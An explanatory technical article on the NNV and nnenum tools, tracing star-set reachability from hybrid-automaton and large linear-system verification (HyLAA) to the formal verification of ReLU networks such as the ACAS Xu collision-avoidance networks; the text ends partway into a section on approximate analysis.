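# NNV and nnenum: verifying neural networks with star sets

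## Hybrid systems, neural controllers and the verification question

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a given set. Testing covers only a sample, and Liu, Strong and colleagues point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that a network that does well on a large sample may still fail on other inputs. Two programs for verification are NNV, a MATLAB toolbox developed by Taylor Johnson's VeriVITAL laboratory at Vanderbilt University, and nnenum, a Python program written by Stanley Bak, now at Stony Brook University. Both grew out of research on hybrid systems, which combine physical motion with discrete switching, and both borrow from that research the star set, a compact description of infinitely many states.

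### Hybrid automata and reachable sets

The usual mathematical model of a hybrid system is the hybrid automaton. Henzinger's *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* introduces it with a thermostat. The thermostat's state consists of a real-valued temperature x and a mode, either Off or On. Each mode has a differential equation that describes the continuous dynamics: ẋ = −0.1x in the Off mode, where the room cools, and ẋ = 5 − 0.1x in the On mode, where it warms.

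A guard is a condition that permits a switch between modes. Here the heater may come on once x < 19 and may go off once x > 21. Each mode also has an invariant, a condition that must hold for the system to remain in that mode. The invariant is x ≥ 18 for Off and x ≤ 22 for On. If the heater is off and the room is at 20 degrees, the temperature reaches 19 after about 0.51 units of time and 18 after about 1.05, and the heater comes on at some moment in between. The model does not specify that moment, so a single starting state has infinitely many possible futures.

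Some switches also change the continuous variables abruptly, by a rule called a reset. The thermostat model has no resets, because turning on a heater does not make the temperature jump. Henzinger's second example uses one for a train on a circular track between 2,000 and 5,000 metres long, where x is the train's distance from a gate. When the train is 100 metres past the gate, at x = −100, the model resets x to some value between 1,900 and 4,900, the remaining distance to the gate on the next lap.

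The reachable set contains every state the system can reach from its starting states. The thermostat's reachable set is simple enough to find by hand and consists of every temperature from 18 to 22 degrees, in either mode. A safety property specifies a set of unsafe states, and *Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Doyen, Frehse and colleagues, 2018) defines a system as safe when its reachable set contains none of them. If "unsafe" means colder than 17 degrees, the thermostat is safe.

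Few systems are this easy to verify. Doyen and colleagues report that safety is undecidable even for rectangular automata, in which each variable's rate of change only has to stay between two constants. This means that no algorithm, however long it runs, can correctly determine safety for every such automaton. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, note that the question sometimes becomes decidable over a finite time, which is one reason engineers usually check only the next few seconds. Even then, the exact set of reachable states can be hard to store. Under a linear differential equation, these states generally form a curved region, which a finite number of flat faces cannot match exactly.

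The usual solution is to compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly more. If this larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the reachable set, so the system is safe. If it does contain unsafe states, the system may still be safe. For example, a crude calculation might put the thermostat between 16 and 23 degrees, a range that includes temperatures below 17 even though no run of the system reaches them. Proving that a system is unsafe requires either a counterexample, meaning a concrete starting state and a run from it that ends in an unsafe state, or an under-approximation, a set that lies wholly inside the reachable set.

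Liu and colleagues call a verification method sound if it answers "holds" only when the property holds, and complete if it never answers "unknown" and answers "violated" only when the property is violated. Even a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. Methods that rely on over-approximation are typically sound but incomplete. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) explain in *NNV* that the tool offers both complete and incomplete methods. When the reachable set computed by its approximate analysis intersects the unsafe set, NNV simulates individual runs to search for a counterexample, and returns "unknown" if it finds none.

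### ReLU networks and the formal question

The networks in most of the later cases are feed-forward networks: numbers enter at one end, pass through a series of layers and leave at the other, without loops. Each layer applies an affine map, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector, and then applies an activation function to every entry of the result. With the ReLU activation function, max(0, x), layer i computes

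z_i = max(0, W_i z_{i−1} + b_i),

where z_0 is the input to the network, W_i the weight matrix and b_i the constant vector. The last layer usually omits the max. Training chooses the weights; verification takes them as fixed.

Write f for the function that the whole network computes, X for a set of inputs and U for a set of unsafe outputs. The reachable set of the network is f(X) = {f(x) : x ∈ X}, and the verification question is whether

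f(X) ∩ U = ∅.

For an image classifier, X might contain every image whose pixels each differ from a given photograph's by at most ε, and U every output that scores some wrong label at least as high as the right one. An empty intersection between U and the outputs reachable from X proves that no change of up to ε per pixel alters the classifier's answer.

A network with one input and two hidden neurons shows the difficulty. Let y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with x between −1 and 2. The output is |x|, so the exact reachable set runs from 0 to 2. Bounding the neurons separately gives a range of 0 to 2 for the first and 0 to 1 for the second, so the bounds on their sum are 0 and 3. If outputs above 2.5 are unsafe, the network is safe, but these bounds cannot prove it because they ignore that both neurons depend on the same x and cannot both be positive at once. Set representations differ largely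 in how much of this dependence they preserve from layer to layer.

The same example explains why people who had worked on hybrid automata took up neural networks. The network computes y = x when x is positive and y = −x when x is negative, so in effect it has two modes, each with its own linear law. For larger networks, *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) defines an activation pattern, a list with a 1 for each hidden neuron whose input is positive and a 0 for each of the others. For any fixed pattern, the entire network is a single affine map. The inputs that share a pattern fill a region with flat sides, because once the pattern of the earlier layers is fixed, each neuron's entry switches between 0 and 1 along a flat boundary.

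*Neural Abstractions* (2023) translates a ReLU network into a hybrid automaton. The network's output gives the rate of change of a physical system, and the automaton has one mode for each pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, with an affine differential equation in each mode. The comparison with hybrid systems is looser for an ordinary classifier, because a set of values moves through layers instead of a set of physical states moving through time. But each ReLU still behaves like a switch whose guard is "this value is negative" and whose reset is "make it zero".

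### Why the question is hard

A network with n hidden neurons has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, but most of them never occur, just as the two neurons in the example are never active together. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* gives a better empirical estimate, the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs. For 300 neurons and five inputs, that is about 2.4 trillion patterns, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ (roughly 10⁹⁰) but still a great many to go through one at a time.

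In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that deciding whether some input in X produces an output in U is NP-complete when linear constraints define both sets. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it, in the sense that a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

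The argument encodes a classic logic puzzle, 3-SAT, as a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which offers three alternatives ("A, or not B, or C"), and the puzzle is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and compute "not x" as 1 − x. For a clause with alternatives q₁, q₂ and q₃, the expression

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

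equals 1 if at least one alternative is true and 0 if none is. Add up these values over all n clauses and define the unsafe output as a total of exactly n. An input of zeros and ones then reaches the unsafe set precisely when it solves the puzzle, so anyone with a fast verifier would also have a fast solver for 3-SAT.

The inputs to a network are real numbers between 0 and 1, so an extra piece of network has to force each one to be exactly 0 or 1. The piece that Katz and colleagues published for this also accepts x = ½. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to equal 0 fixes the error, because that happens only at x = 0 and x = 1.

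The other half of the claim is that solutions are quick to check. One can check a solution by running the input through the network and inspecting the output, but Sälzer and Lange (2021) observed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that an input made of real numbers might take unboundedly many digits to write down. The expanded version of their paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), directly proves a bound on the number of digits needed. Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem remains NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, for networks with just one layer.

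The ReLU makes verification hard. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that if every neuron passes its value on unchanged, verification reduces to linear programming, where fast algorithms can find a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities. Verifying a ReLU network under one fixed activation pattern is equally easy. The difficulty comes from the number of patterns, and no simple restriction on the network seems to help. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), the problem remains hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and only a few small weights per neuron, so practical tools need heuristics.

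NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many real networks are much easier to verify. It does mean that a sound and complete verifier will probably always run out of time on some instances. A counterexample is a short proof that a property is violated, but nobody knows of a way to give a comparably short proof of every property that holds.

### Open loop and closed loop

The network verification described so far is open-loop, meaning that it checks only a network's outputs for a set of inputs. When a network steers a vehicle, its outputs affect its later inputs, so closed-loop verification analyzes the network together with the plant, the physical system it controls.

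Tran and colleagues use the example of adaptive cruise control, in which one car follows another. The following car's radar measures the gap and the relative speed, and a ReLU network sets the acceleration every 0.1 seconds. An open-loop question might be whether the network outputs a braking command for every reading with a gap under 50 metres and a lead car at least 5 metres per second slower. A verifier can answer this by passing the set of readings through the network once.

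Tran and colleagues ask a closed-loop question about whether a following car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the driver in front brakes suddenly. The gap must stay at or above 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. The following car starts between 30 and 31 metres along the road, at 30 to 30.5 metres per second, and the lead car starts between 90 and 92 metres along. The initial gap is therefore at least 59 metres and the required gap at most 52.7, so every run begins safely. Whether it stays safe depends on 50 successive decisions by the network and on the motion of both cars between decisions.

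A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the other. The network might brake on every reading in the open-loop test but too gently to keep the distance. Or it might fail the open-loop test only on readings that never occur on the road. Over-approximation is also a bigger problem in closed-loop analysis, because any excess added to the set at one step carries into the starting set for the next, and over 50 steps it can grow until the result is useless. The combined system is a hybrid system, since the cars move continuously and the acceleration command jumps ten times a second.

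### The people

Johnson and Bak both received doctorates from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in 2013. Johnson's was in electrical and computer engineering, with a dissertation on networks of hybrid automata, and Bak's was in computer science. According to his curriculum vitae, Johnson joined the University of Texas at Arlington in 2013, moved to Vanderbilt in 2016, and helped found VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers. Bak worked at the US Air Force Research Laboratory until 2018, then helped run a research consultancy, Safe Sky Analytics, and joined Stony Brook in 2020, according to his university page, *Stanley Bak*. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes further work on nnenum by Ali Arjomandbigdeli, a Stony Brook student, under Bak's supervision.

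Johnson spent the summers of 2014 and 2015 at the Air Force laboratory, where he worked with Bak. HyST grew out of the first visit, according to the project page, VeriVITAL's *HyST*. Several good programs for analysing hybrid automata already existed, but each had its own modelling language, so trying a second program meant rewriting the model. *HYST* (Bak, Bogomolov and Johnson, 2015) presented a translator that converts models from the format of one such program, SpaceEx, into the formats of three others, Flow*, dReach and HyCreate. It can also transform a model during translation, sometimes making it easier to analyse. NNV later used HyST to read plant models.

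Hoang-Dung Tran, the first author of the 2020 paper on NNV, was Johnson's doctoral student. A tutorial by Duggirala, Fan and colleagues (2016) still lists both of them at Arlington. Tran finished at Vanderbilt in August 2020 with a thesis on systems with learned components. The university reported in *Tran receives IEEE cyber physical systems dissertation award* (2021) that the thesis won the award for its use of star sets. He then taught at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln and is now an assistant professor at the University of Florida. Before working on neural networks, he and Johnson studied how to verify linear systems with very many variables.

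## Large linear systems and the origin of star sets

In a linear system, the state x, a list of n numbers, changes at the rate ẋ = Ax, where A is a fixed n × n matrix. An affine system adds a constant vector b, so ẋ = Ax + b. Engineers get very large systems of this kind when they lay a grid over a physical object and treat the value at each grid point as a variable. A 100 × 100 grid over a metal plate gives 10,000 variables.

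*Parsimonious, Simulation based Verification of Linear Systems* (Duggirala and Viswanathan, 2016) described two established ways to compute the reachable set. One follows every corner of the set of starting states, and a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners. The other simulates the system from many starting points and encloses each run in a region wide enough to cover neighbouring runs, which takes more runs the closer the unsafe set is to the reachable set. The paper's own method needed only n + 1 simulations, and it introduced the generalized star set, or star set, to store the result.

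### Superposition

Write ξ(x₀, t) for the state at time t of the run that starts at x₀. In an affine system,

ξ(x₀, t) = e^{At} x₀ + r(t),

where the matrix e^{At}, called the matrix exponential, depends only on A and t, and r(t) is the accumulated effect of b. Since r(t) is the same for every starting state, it cancels when one run is subtracted from another:

ξ(c + v, t) − ξ(c, t) = e^{At} v.

The right-hand side is linear in v. Bak and Duggirala, in *Direct Verification of Linear Systems with over 10000 Dimensions*, give the simplest instance: with b = 0, if the run from (1, 0) reaches (a, b), the run from (2, 0) reaches (2a, 2b). In general, for any weights α₁, …, α_m,

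ξ(c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m, t) = ξ(c, t) + α₁v₁′ + … + α_m v_m′,

where v_i′ = ξ(c + v_i, t) − ξ(c, t). This is the superposition principle. One simulation from the centre c and one from each point c + v_i supply everything on the right, so together they determine where every starting state has gone. The weights stay the same throughout. Nobody even has to know A, as long as the system is linear and a simulator for it exists.

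Superposition does not hold for nonlinear systems. Under ẋ = x², the run from 0 stays at 0 and the run from 1 reaches 4/3 at time 1/4. Superposition would then put the run from 2 at 8/3, but that run reaches 4. Nonlinear plants, such as the cars in a later case, therefore need other methods.

### The star set and its operations

A star set is a triple ⟨c, V, P⟩. It has a centre c, a matrix V whose columns are the basis vectors v₁, …, v_m, and a predicate P, which is a condition on the weights α. It represents the set

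{ c + Vα : P(α) is true }.

The weights are the predicate variables. Duggirala and Viswanathan allowed any predicate, so α₁² + α₂² ≤ 1 gives a disc or an ellipse, and some predicates give sets that are not convex. HyLAA, NNV and nnenum use linear star sets, in which P is a list of linear inequalities, Cα ≤ d. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) sets out the operations that make this form useful. Each follows from substituting c + Vα for x.

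An affine map sends x to Wx + q. Applied to a point of the star, it gives

W(c + Vα) + q = (Wc + q) + (WV)α,

so the new star is ⟨Wc + q, WV, P⟩, with the predicate untouched. Letting time pass is a map of this kind with W = e^{At} and q = r(t).

A half-space is the set of points that satisfy one linear inequality, h·x ≤ g. A point of the star lies in it exactly when

(hᵀV)α ≤ g − h·c.

To intersect the star with the half-space, a program appends this inequality to Cα ≤ d and leaves c and V alone.

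The star is empty when no α satisfies Cα ≤ d, which a linear-programming solver can determine. The same kind of solver finds bounds. The largest value of w·x over the star is

w·c + max { (wᵀV)α : Cα ≤ d },

and choosing w as a coordinate axis gives the upper bound on one variable.

To check safety, the program intersects the star at time t with the half-spaces that define the unsafe set, then tests whether the intersection is empty. If it is not, the solver returns a value of α, and putting that α into the star at time 0 gives the starting state of a counterexample.

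### A worked example

For example, the states of the oscillator ẋ = y, ẏ = −x move clockwise in circles around the origin. Suppose the initial state can be anywhere in the box 1 ≤ x ≤ 2, 0 ≤ y ≤ 1. As a star, this box has centre (1.5, 0.5), basis vectors (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), and the predicate −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1.

By time π/2 every state has made a quarter turn, from (x, y) to (y, −x). Three simulations give:

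- from the centre (1.5, 0.5) to (0.5, −1.5);
- from (2, 0.5) to (0.5, −2);
- from (1.5, 1) to (1, −1.5).

Subtracting the first end point from the other two gives the new basis vectors, (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0). The reachable set at π/2 is therefore

x = 0.5 + 0.5α₂, y = −1.5 − 0.5α₁,

with the same limits on α₁ and α₂ as before.

Suppose that states with y ≤ −1.9 are unsafe. Substituting for y gives −1.5 − 0.5α₁ ≤ −1.9, or α₁ ≥ 0.8. The predicate still has solutions when this inequality is added, so the system is unsafe. One solution, α = (0.8, 0), gives a counterexample that runs from (1.9, 0.5) to (0.5, −1.9). Since x = 1.5 + 0.5α₁ at time 0, the starting states that lead to unsafe states at time π/2 form the strip where x ≥ 1.9.

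### Polytopes, zonotopes and constrained zonotopes

A convex polytope, a bounded set with flat faces, can also be stored directly as a list of inequalities on x. Cutting it with a half-space is trivial. Multiplying it by a matrix is easy when the matrix has an inverse, as e^{At} always does, but a projection onto a few variables has no inverse, and neither do most weight matrices in a neural network. Scott, Raimondo and colleagues (2016), in *Constrained zonotopes*, note that in these cases the number of inequalities can grow exponentially, and that beyond about five dimensions, work with polytopes takes a great deal of computation and becomes numerically unstable.

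A zonotope is a star set whose weights each range freely over [−1, 1]. It is as easy to map as any other star and quicker to bound. The largest value of w·x is w·c + |w·v₁| + … + |w·v_m|, so finding it doesn't require solving a linear program. However, a zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, so it cannot represent the triangle that remains when the condition x + y ≤ 1.5 cuts the starting box of the example. A star can represent the triangle by adding just the inequality α₁ + α₂ ≤ −1.

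| Representation | Affine map | Cut by a half-space | Bound in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities on x | Easy with an inverse, otherwise up to exponential | One more inequality | Linear program |
| Zonotope | Matrix multiplication | Usually no longer a zonotope | Simple sum |
| Constrained zonotope | Matrix multiplication | One more variable and one more equation | Linear program |
| Linear star set | Matrix multiplication | One more inequality | Linear program |

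Constrained zonotopes can describe exactly the same bounded sets as linear star sets, which is an objection to the novelty of star sets. Scott and colleagues kept the weights between −1 and 1 but also required them to satisfy a list of linear equations, and proved that the sets of this form are exactly the convex polytopes. A linear star set with a bounded predicate is also a convex polytope, and any convex polytope can be written as a star with its own inequalities as the predicate, the origin as the centre and the coordinate axes as the basis. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*, correctly call constrained zonotopes a special case of star sets, but the linear stars that are not constrained zonotopes are all unbounded.

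In practice, constrained zonotopes and star sets differ in how they record a cut. To make the triangle above, Zhang and Xu's formula for a half-space cut adds a third weight ξ₃, also between −1 and 1, and the equation ξ₁ + ξ₂ + 0.5ξ₃ = −1.5. A star set keeps its two weights and gains one inequality. This is convenient for NNV and nnenum, which make many cuts as they split stars at ReLUs. It probably matters less in the solver, since the simplex method adds a variable of its own for each inequality. Constrained zonotopes came with a different advantage, because Scott and colleagues developed ways to enclose one in a simpler one when its description grows too long.

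### From the first experiments to HyLAA

Duggirala and Viswanathan compared their method with SpaceEx, a leading program for linear hybrid systems. On a helicopter model with 28 variables, their method ran 29 simulations and checked safety in 4.8 seconds, while SpaceEx took about two minutes. On a 10-variable model of a vehicle platoon, their method took 0.36 seconds, while SpaceEx did not finish within the five-minute limit. They claimed their method was at least ten times faster, but on their water-tank models it was only about five times faster.

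The method also covers the moments between time steps. It uses simulations that return a small region guaranteed to contain the run throughout each interval. If no region is wider than ε, the centre of the star can be off by up to ε and each basis vector by up to 2ε. Scaling the description so that each of the n weights is at most 1/n in size limits the total error to 3ε. Enlarging the star by 3ε in every direction therefore gives an over-approximation for the whole interval.

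In *HyLAA* (Hybrid Linear Automata Analyzer), Bak and Duggirala (2017) gave up this coverage to get exact answers about simulations. The tool computes every state that a fixed-step simulation could visit. They call this simulation-equivalent reachability. It reports a system as unsafe only when it can produce a run that reaches an unsafe state.

The oscillator example shows how checking only at time steps can miss a violation. Suppose the unsafe condition is y ≤ −2.2 and the time step is π/4. The lowest value of y at any step is about −2.12, so HyLAA would report that the system is safe. But the run from the corner (2, 1) dips to −2.24 at about time 2.03, between two steps. A smaller step would catch this violation, but any fixed step can miss a shorter one. HyLAA also treats floating-point arithmetic and the underlying simulator as exact. A user can check a counterexample by simulating it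 again at higher accuracy, but has no comparable way to check a "safe" verdict.

HyLAA also handles hybrid automata. When part of a star violates a mode's invariant, HyLAA removes that part by adding an inequality. Guards are harder to handle because a star may satisfy a guard at many successive steps and produce a new star each time. HyLAA merges these stars into a larger one, which may include unreachable states. If the merged star then reaches a guard that no actual run reaches, HyLAA splits it and tries again.

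To test how well the method scaled, Bak and Duggirala put many copies of the helicopter into one model. On a laptop, HyLAA analysed 13 helicopters (365 variables) in under a minute and 38 helicopters (1,065 variables) in under 20 minutes. It was generally faster than SpaceEx, but SpaceEx was solving a harder problem, because it covers all times, and it ran with default settings. Those settings also gave looser results. With two helicopters, HyLAA bounded one variable between −0.45 and 0.45, while one of SpaceEx's algorithms allowed it to exceed 20.

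### Systems with changing inputs

*Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs* (Bak and Duggirala, 2017) extended HyLAA to systems with inputs such as wind, sensor noise and commands. These systems have the form ẋ = Ax + Bu, where the input u can take a new value from a bounded set at every time step. The possible effects of each step's input form a star. The reachable set is the Minkowski sum of these stars and the star computed without inputs, meaning the set of all points obtained by adding one point from each.

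Adding two stars only requires adding their centres, putting their basis vectors side by side and keeping both predicates. But the sum has the predicate variables of both, so a system with three inputs gains three variables per step, or 8,226 after 2,742 steps. Bak and Duggirala avoided most of this growth by using the fact that the maximum of w·x over a sum of sets equals the sum of the maxima over each set. HyLAA solves a small linear program for each new star and keeps a running total. It builds the full problem only when the totals do not rule out a violation.

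They tested it on nine benchmarks that Tran, Nguyen and Johnson had proposed in 2016. They also changed each benchmark's unsafe condition so that every system had a safe and an unsafe version. HyLAA settled all 18 problems, and some of its times are listed below.

| System | Variables | Safe version | Unsafe version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 9 | 2.3 s | 0.4 s |
| Building | 49 | 2.7 s | 0.9 s |
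| Space-station module | 271 | 1 min 28 s | 1 min 23 s |
| Beam | 349 | 1 min 23 s | 1 min 19 s |
| Electrical circuit (MNA5) | 10,914 | 6 h 23 min | 37 min 27 s |

SpaceEx succeeded only on the motor and the building.

Three of the nine systems violated their original safety conditions, which had been chosen from simulations with constant inputs. In the model of the International Space Station's Russian service module, HyLAA found a complicated sequence of changes to three inputs that pushed an output past its limit at time 13.71. A more accurate simulation confirmed the violation. HyLAA found no violation when the inputs were constant, and S-TaLiRo, which searches for violations by running simulations and adjusting them, did not find the violation in 2,000 runs over 4.5 hours.

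### A billion variables

With n variables, e^{At} has n² entries and is usually dense even when A is mostly zeros. For a million variables it would fill about 8 terabytes. Bak, Tran and Johnson (2019), in *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*, avoided computing it in full. If the unsafe condition involves only o combinations of the variables, collected in a matrix M with o rows, then the safety check needs only

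M e^{At} V,

a matrix with o rows and one column per basis vector. Simulating from each basis vector produces it column by column. Simulating the transposed system, ẋ = Aᵀx, from each row of M produces it row by row, so the program can choose whichever requires fewer runs.

Each simulation exploits the zeros in A. It approximates the run as a combination of the vectors v, Av, A²v and so on, which span a Krylov subspace, and adds vectors until a computed error bound falls below 10⁻⁶. When A is symmetric, each new vector depends only on the previous two, so the program can keep the few numbers it needs from each vector and discard the rest.

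On a version of the MNA5 circuit with 10,923 variables and 20,000 time steps, the method took 3.8 seconds, compared with just over 24 hours for an earlier analysis. It also verified a system of 2.7 million helicopters, with 76 million variables, in 79 minutes on a rented 40-core machine. Eight variables per helicopter were uncertain, but the unsafe condition concerned a single average, so one transposed simulation was enough.

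The billion-variable system models heat spreading through a cube, divided into a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 points. A region at one edge starts at a temperature between 0.9 and 1.1, and the rest starts at 0. Bak and colleagues computed the highest temperature the centre could reach, 0.00877, in 29 hours and 46 minutes. A 10 × 10 × 10 grid is too coarse and gives 0.02934, more than three times as much. A grid with 500 points per side gives nearly the same result as the finest grid, 0.00890, in 1 hour and 46 minutes.

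This example suits the method unusually well because the matrix is symmetric and mostly zeros, the question concerns only one output, and the only uncertainty is the initial temperature of the heated region. The starting states therefore form a line segment in a billion-dimensional space, and at each time step the temperature at the centre ranges from 0.9 to 1.1 times the result of one simulation.

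## Aircraft collision avoidance: the first star-set analysis of a neural network

Each layer of a ReLU network applies an affine map and then a ReLU. A star set can represent the result of an affine map exactly, and a ReLU is linear on either side of zero. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, by Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2019), used these properties to build two algorithms, one exact and one approximate, which became the core of NNV. The main test used a set of networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

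### From a lookup table to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS. ACAS X is a newer family of systems, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft, the intruder, comes near, ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn is needed), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3.

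The designers used dynamic programming, a method for planning a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes, to compute a score for every advisory in every situation. Seven variables describe a situation: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the grid over these variables has 120 million points. With five scores per point, the table takes more than 2 GB, even after engineers reduced it by a factor of 180. Many aircraft use old computers because certifying new ones is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues wanted a version under 120 MB.

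A single neural network with about 600,000 parameters, trained to reproduce the table's scores, needed only 2.4 MB. Its preferred advisory differed from the table's at 2% of the grid points. However, computing an advisory took 50 times as long as looking it up. The solution was to train 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation and five previous advisories. Only one of them has to run in a given situation, and it takes the remaining five variables as inputs.

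In 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near collision was slightly lower with the final networks (1.45 in 10,000) than with the table (1.47 in 10,000). The networks reversed the direction of a turn more often, in 3.1% of encounters compared with 2.7% for the table.

Katz and colleagues used a similar set of 45 networks for verification. Each has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, and together they take up less than 3 MB. They were an early prototype, so proofs about them do not cover the software on any actual aircraft. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes another way to shrink the table, by storing it as graphs of yes-or-no tests.

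### Two properties

In these networks, the preferred advisory is the one with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks, and two of these appear in most later experiments.

The oncoming-intruder property requires that a network never output "clear of conflict" as its advisory when an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. It applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, the aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder is flying at 960 feet per second or more.

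The slower-intruder property requires the same thing when the intruder is directly ahead but flying in the same direction. The intruder flies at 700 to 800 feet per second, and the aircraft behind it flies at 1,000 or more.

Both properties are open-loop and fairly weak. A network that always preferred a left turn would satisfy them, even if the turn led into the intruder's path. In the oncoming case, the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they would meet in less than a second, too soon for a turn to help much. A proof therefore shows that the network responds sensibly in a small region of its input space. Whether its advice prevents collisions depends on the whole encounter, which a later case covers.

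Even so, checks of this kind can reveal real faults. Another of the ten properties covers a certain range of positions and speeds when the previous advisory was "weak left" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for another 100 seconds. The network should then either repeat "weak left" or give "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues found an input for which it did neither and contradicted the lookup table.

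### Exact analysis

The exact algorithm starts with a star set of inputs and works through the network one layer at a time. For each star that enters a layer, it takes five steps:

1. It applies the layer's affine map.
2. It solves linear programs to find the lowest and highest values, l and u, that each neuron's input xᵢ takes over the star. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU leaves the value unchanged. If u ≤ 0, the neuron always outputs 0.
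3. At each unstable neuron, where l < 0 < u, it splits the star in two by adding xᵢ ≥ 0 to one copy of the predicate and xᵢ < 0 to the other.
4. In the part where xᵢ is negative, it projects the star onto xᵢ = 0 by setting the i-th entry of the centre and of every basis vector to 0.
5. It collects the resulting stars and passes their union to the next layer.

Let M be the identity matrix with its i-th diagonal entry changed to 0. Then steps 3 and 4 replace the star ⟨c, V, P⟩ with

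⟨c, V, P and xᵢ ≥ 0⟩ ∪ ⟨Mc, MV, P and xᵢ < 0⟩.

Since M has no inverse, this projection would take a lot of computation for a polytope stored as inequalities on x. None of the steps adds error, so the union of the last layer's output stars is exactly the reachable set.

A small network shows the algorithm at work. Its inputs a₁ and a₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and it computes

h₁ = max(0, a₁ + a₂), h₂ = max(0, a₁ − a₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

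The input star has its centre at the origin and the coordinate axes as its basis, so the predicate variables α₁ and α₂ are the two inputs. After the first affine map, the hidden neurons receive α₁ + α₂ and α₁ − α₂. Both values range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable. The algorithm splits the star at the first neuron and then splits each half at the second.

| Active neurons | Inequalities added to the predicate | y | Range of y |
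|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0 | 2α₁ | 0 to 2 |
| h₁ only | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0, α₁ − α₂ < 0 | α₁ + α₂ | 0 to 2 |
| h₂ only | α₁ + α₂ < 0, α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0 | α₁ − α₂ | 0 to 2 |
| Neither | α₁ + α₂ < 0, α₁ − α₂ < 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact range of y is therefore 0 to 2, which proves the property y ≤ 2.5.

Every unstable neuron can double the number of stars, so a network with N neurons can produce up to 2ᴺ of them. Each star has the same predicate variables as the input star and at most N more inequalities. If the input star has p inequalities and the safety condition has s, checking safety may require solving 2ᴺ linear programs, each with up to N + p + s inequalities.

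In practice the number of stars is often much smaller. One of the ACAS Xu networks, which has 300 neurons, produced 421 stars for the slower-intruder inputs. The algorithm can also process the stars separately, so the work is easy to spread over many processor cores.

### The complete set of counterexamples

Since exact analysis never adds a predicate variable, the same α identifies both an input and the output it produces. Tran and colleagues used this to find every input that violates a property. They added the unsafe condition to the predicate of each output star, then combined that predicate with the centre and basis vectors of the original input star. The union of the resulting stars is exactly the set of counterexamples.

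Suppose that outputs with y ≥ 1.5 are unsafe in the small network. In the star where both neurons are active, this condition becomes 2α₁ ≥ 1.5, so the counterexamples are the inputs with a₁ ≥ 0.75 and a₂ between −a₁ and a₁. Each of the two stars with one active neuron adds a triangle of counterexamples. One triangle has corners at (0.75, 0.75), (0.5, 1) and (1, 1), and the other is its mirror image below the a₁ axis. The star with no active neurons has no counterexamples. In total, the counterexamples cover about 14% of the input square.

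Tran and colleagues ran a test on the ACAS Xu network for a previous advisory of "weak left" and 80 seconds until loss of vertical separation. This network satisfies the slower-intruder property, so they made up a property that it would violate. An output was unsafe if the score for "clear of conflict" was at least 15.8 and the score for "strong right" was at most 15.09. Of the 421 output stars, 60 contained unsafe outputs. Constructing the complete set of counterexamples from these 60 stars took 0.99 seconds, excluding the time to compute the reachable set.

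Random simulation can often find a single counterexample with less computation than exact analysis. Exact analysis can produce the complete set of counterexamples, but only if it finishes. This set shows how much of the input region is affected, and engineers could use it for additional training examples. Tran and colleagues knew of no other method that could produce it, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) still lists this capability among NNV's features.

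### Approximate analysis

Approximate analysis avoids splitting and keeps a single star per layer. At an unstable neuron it replaces the output of the ReLU with a new predicate variable, β, and adds three inequalities:

β ≥ 0, β ≥ xᵢ, β ≤ u(xᵢ − l)/(u − l).

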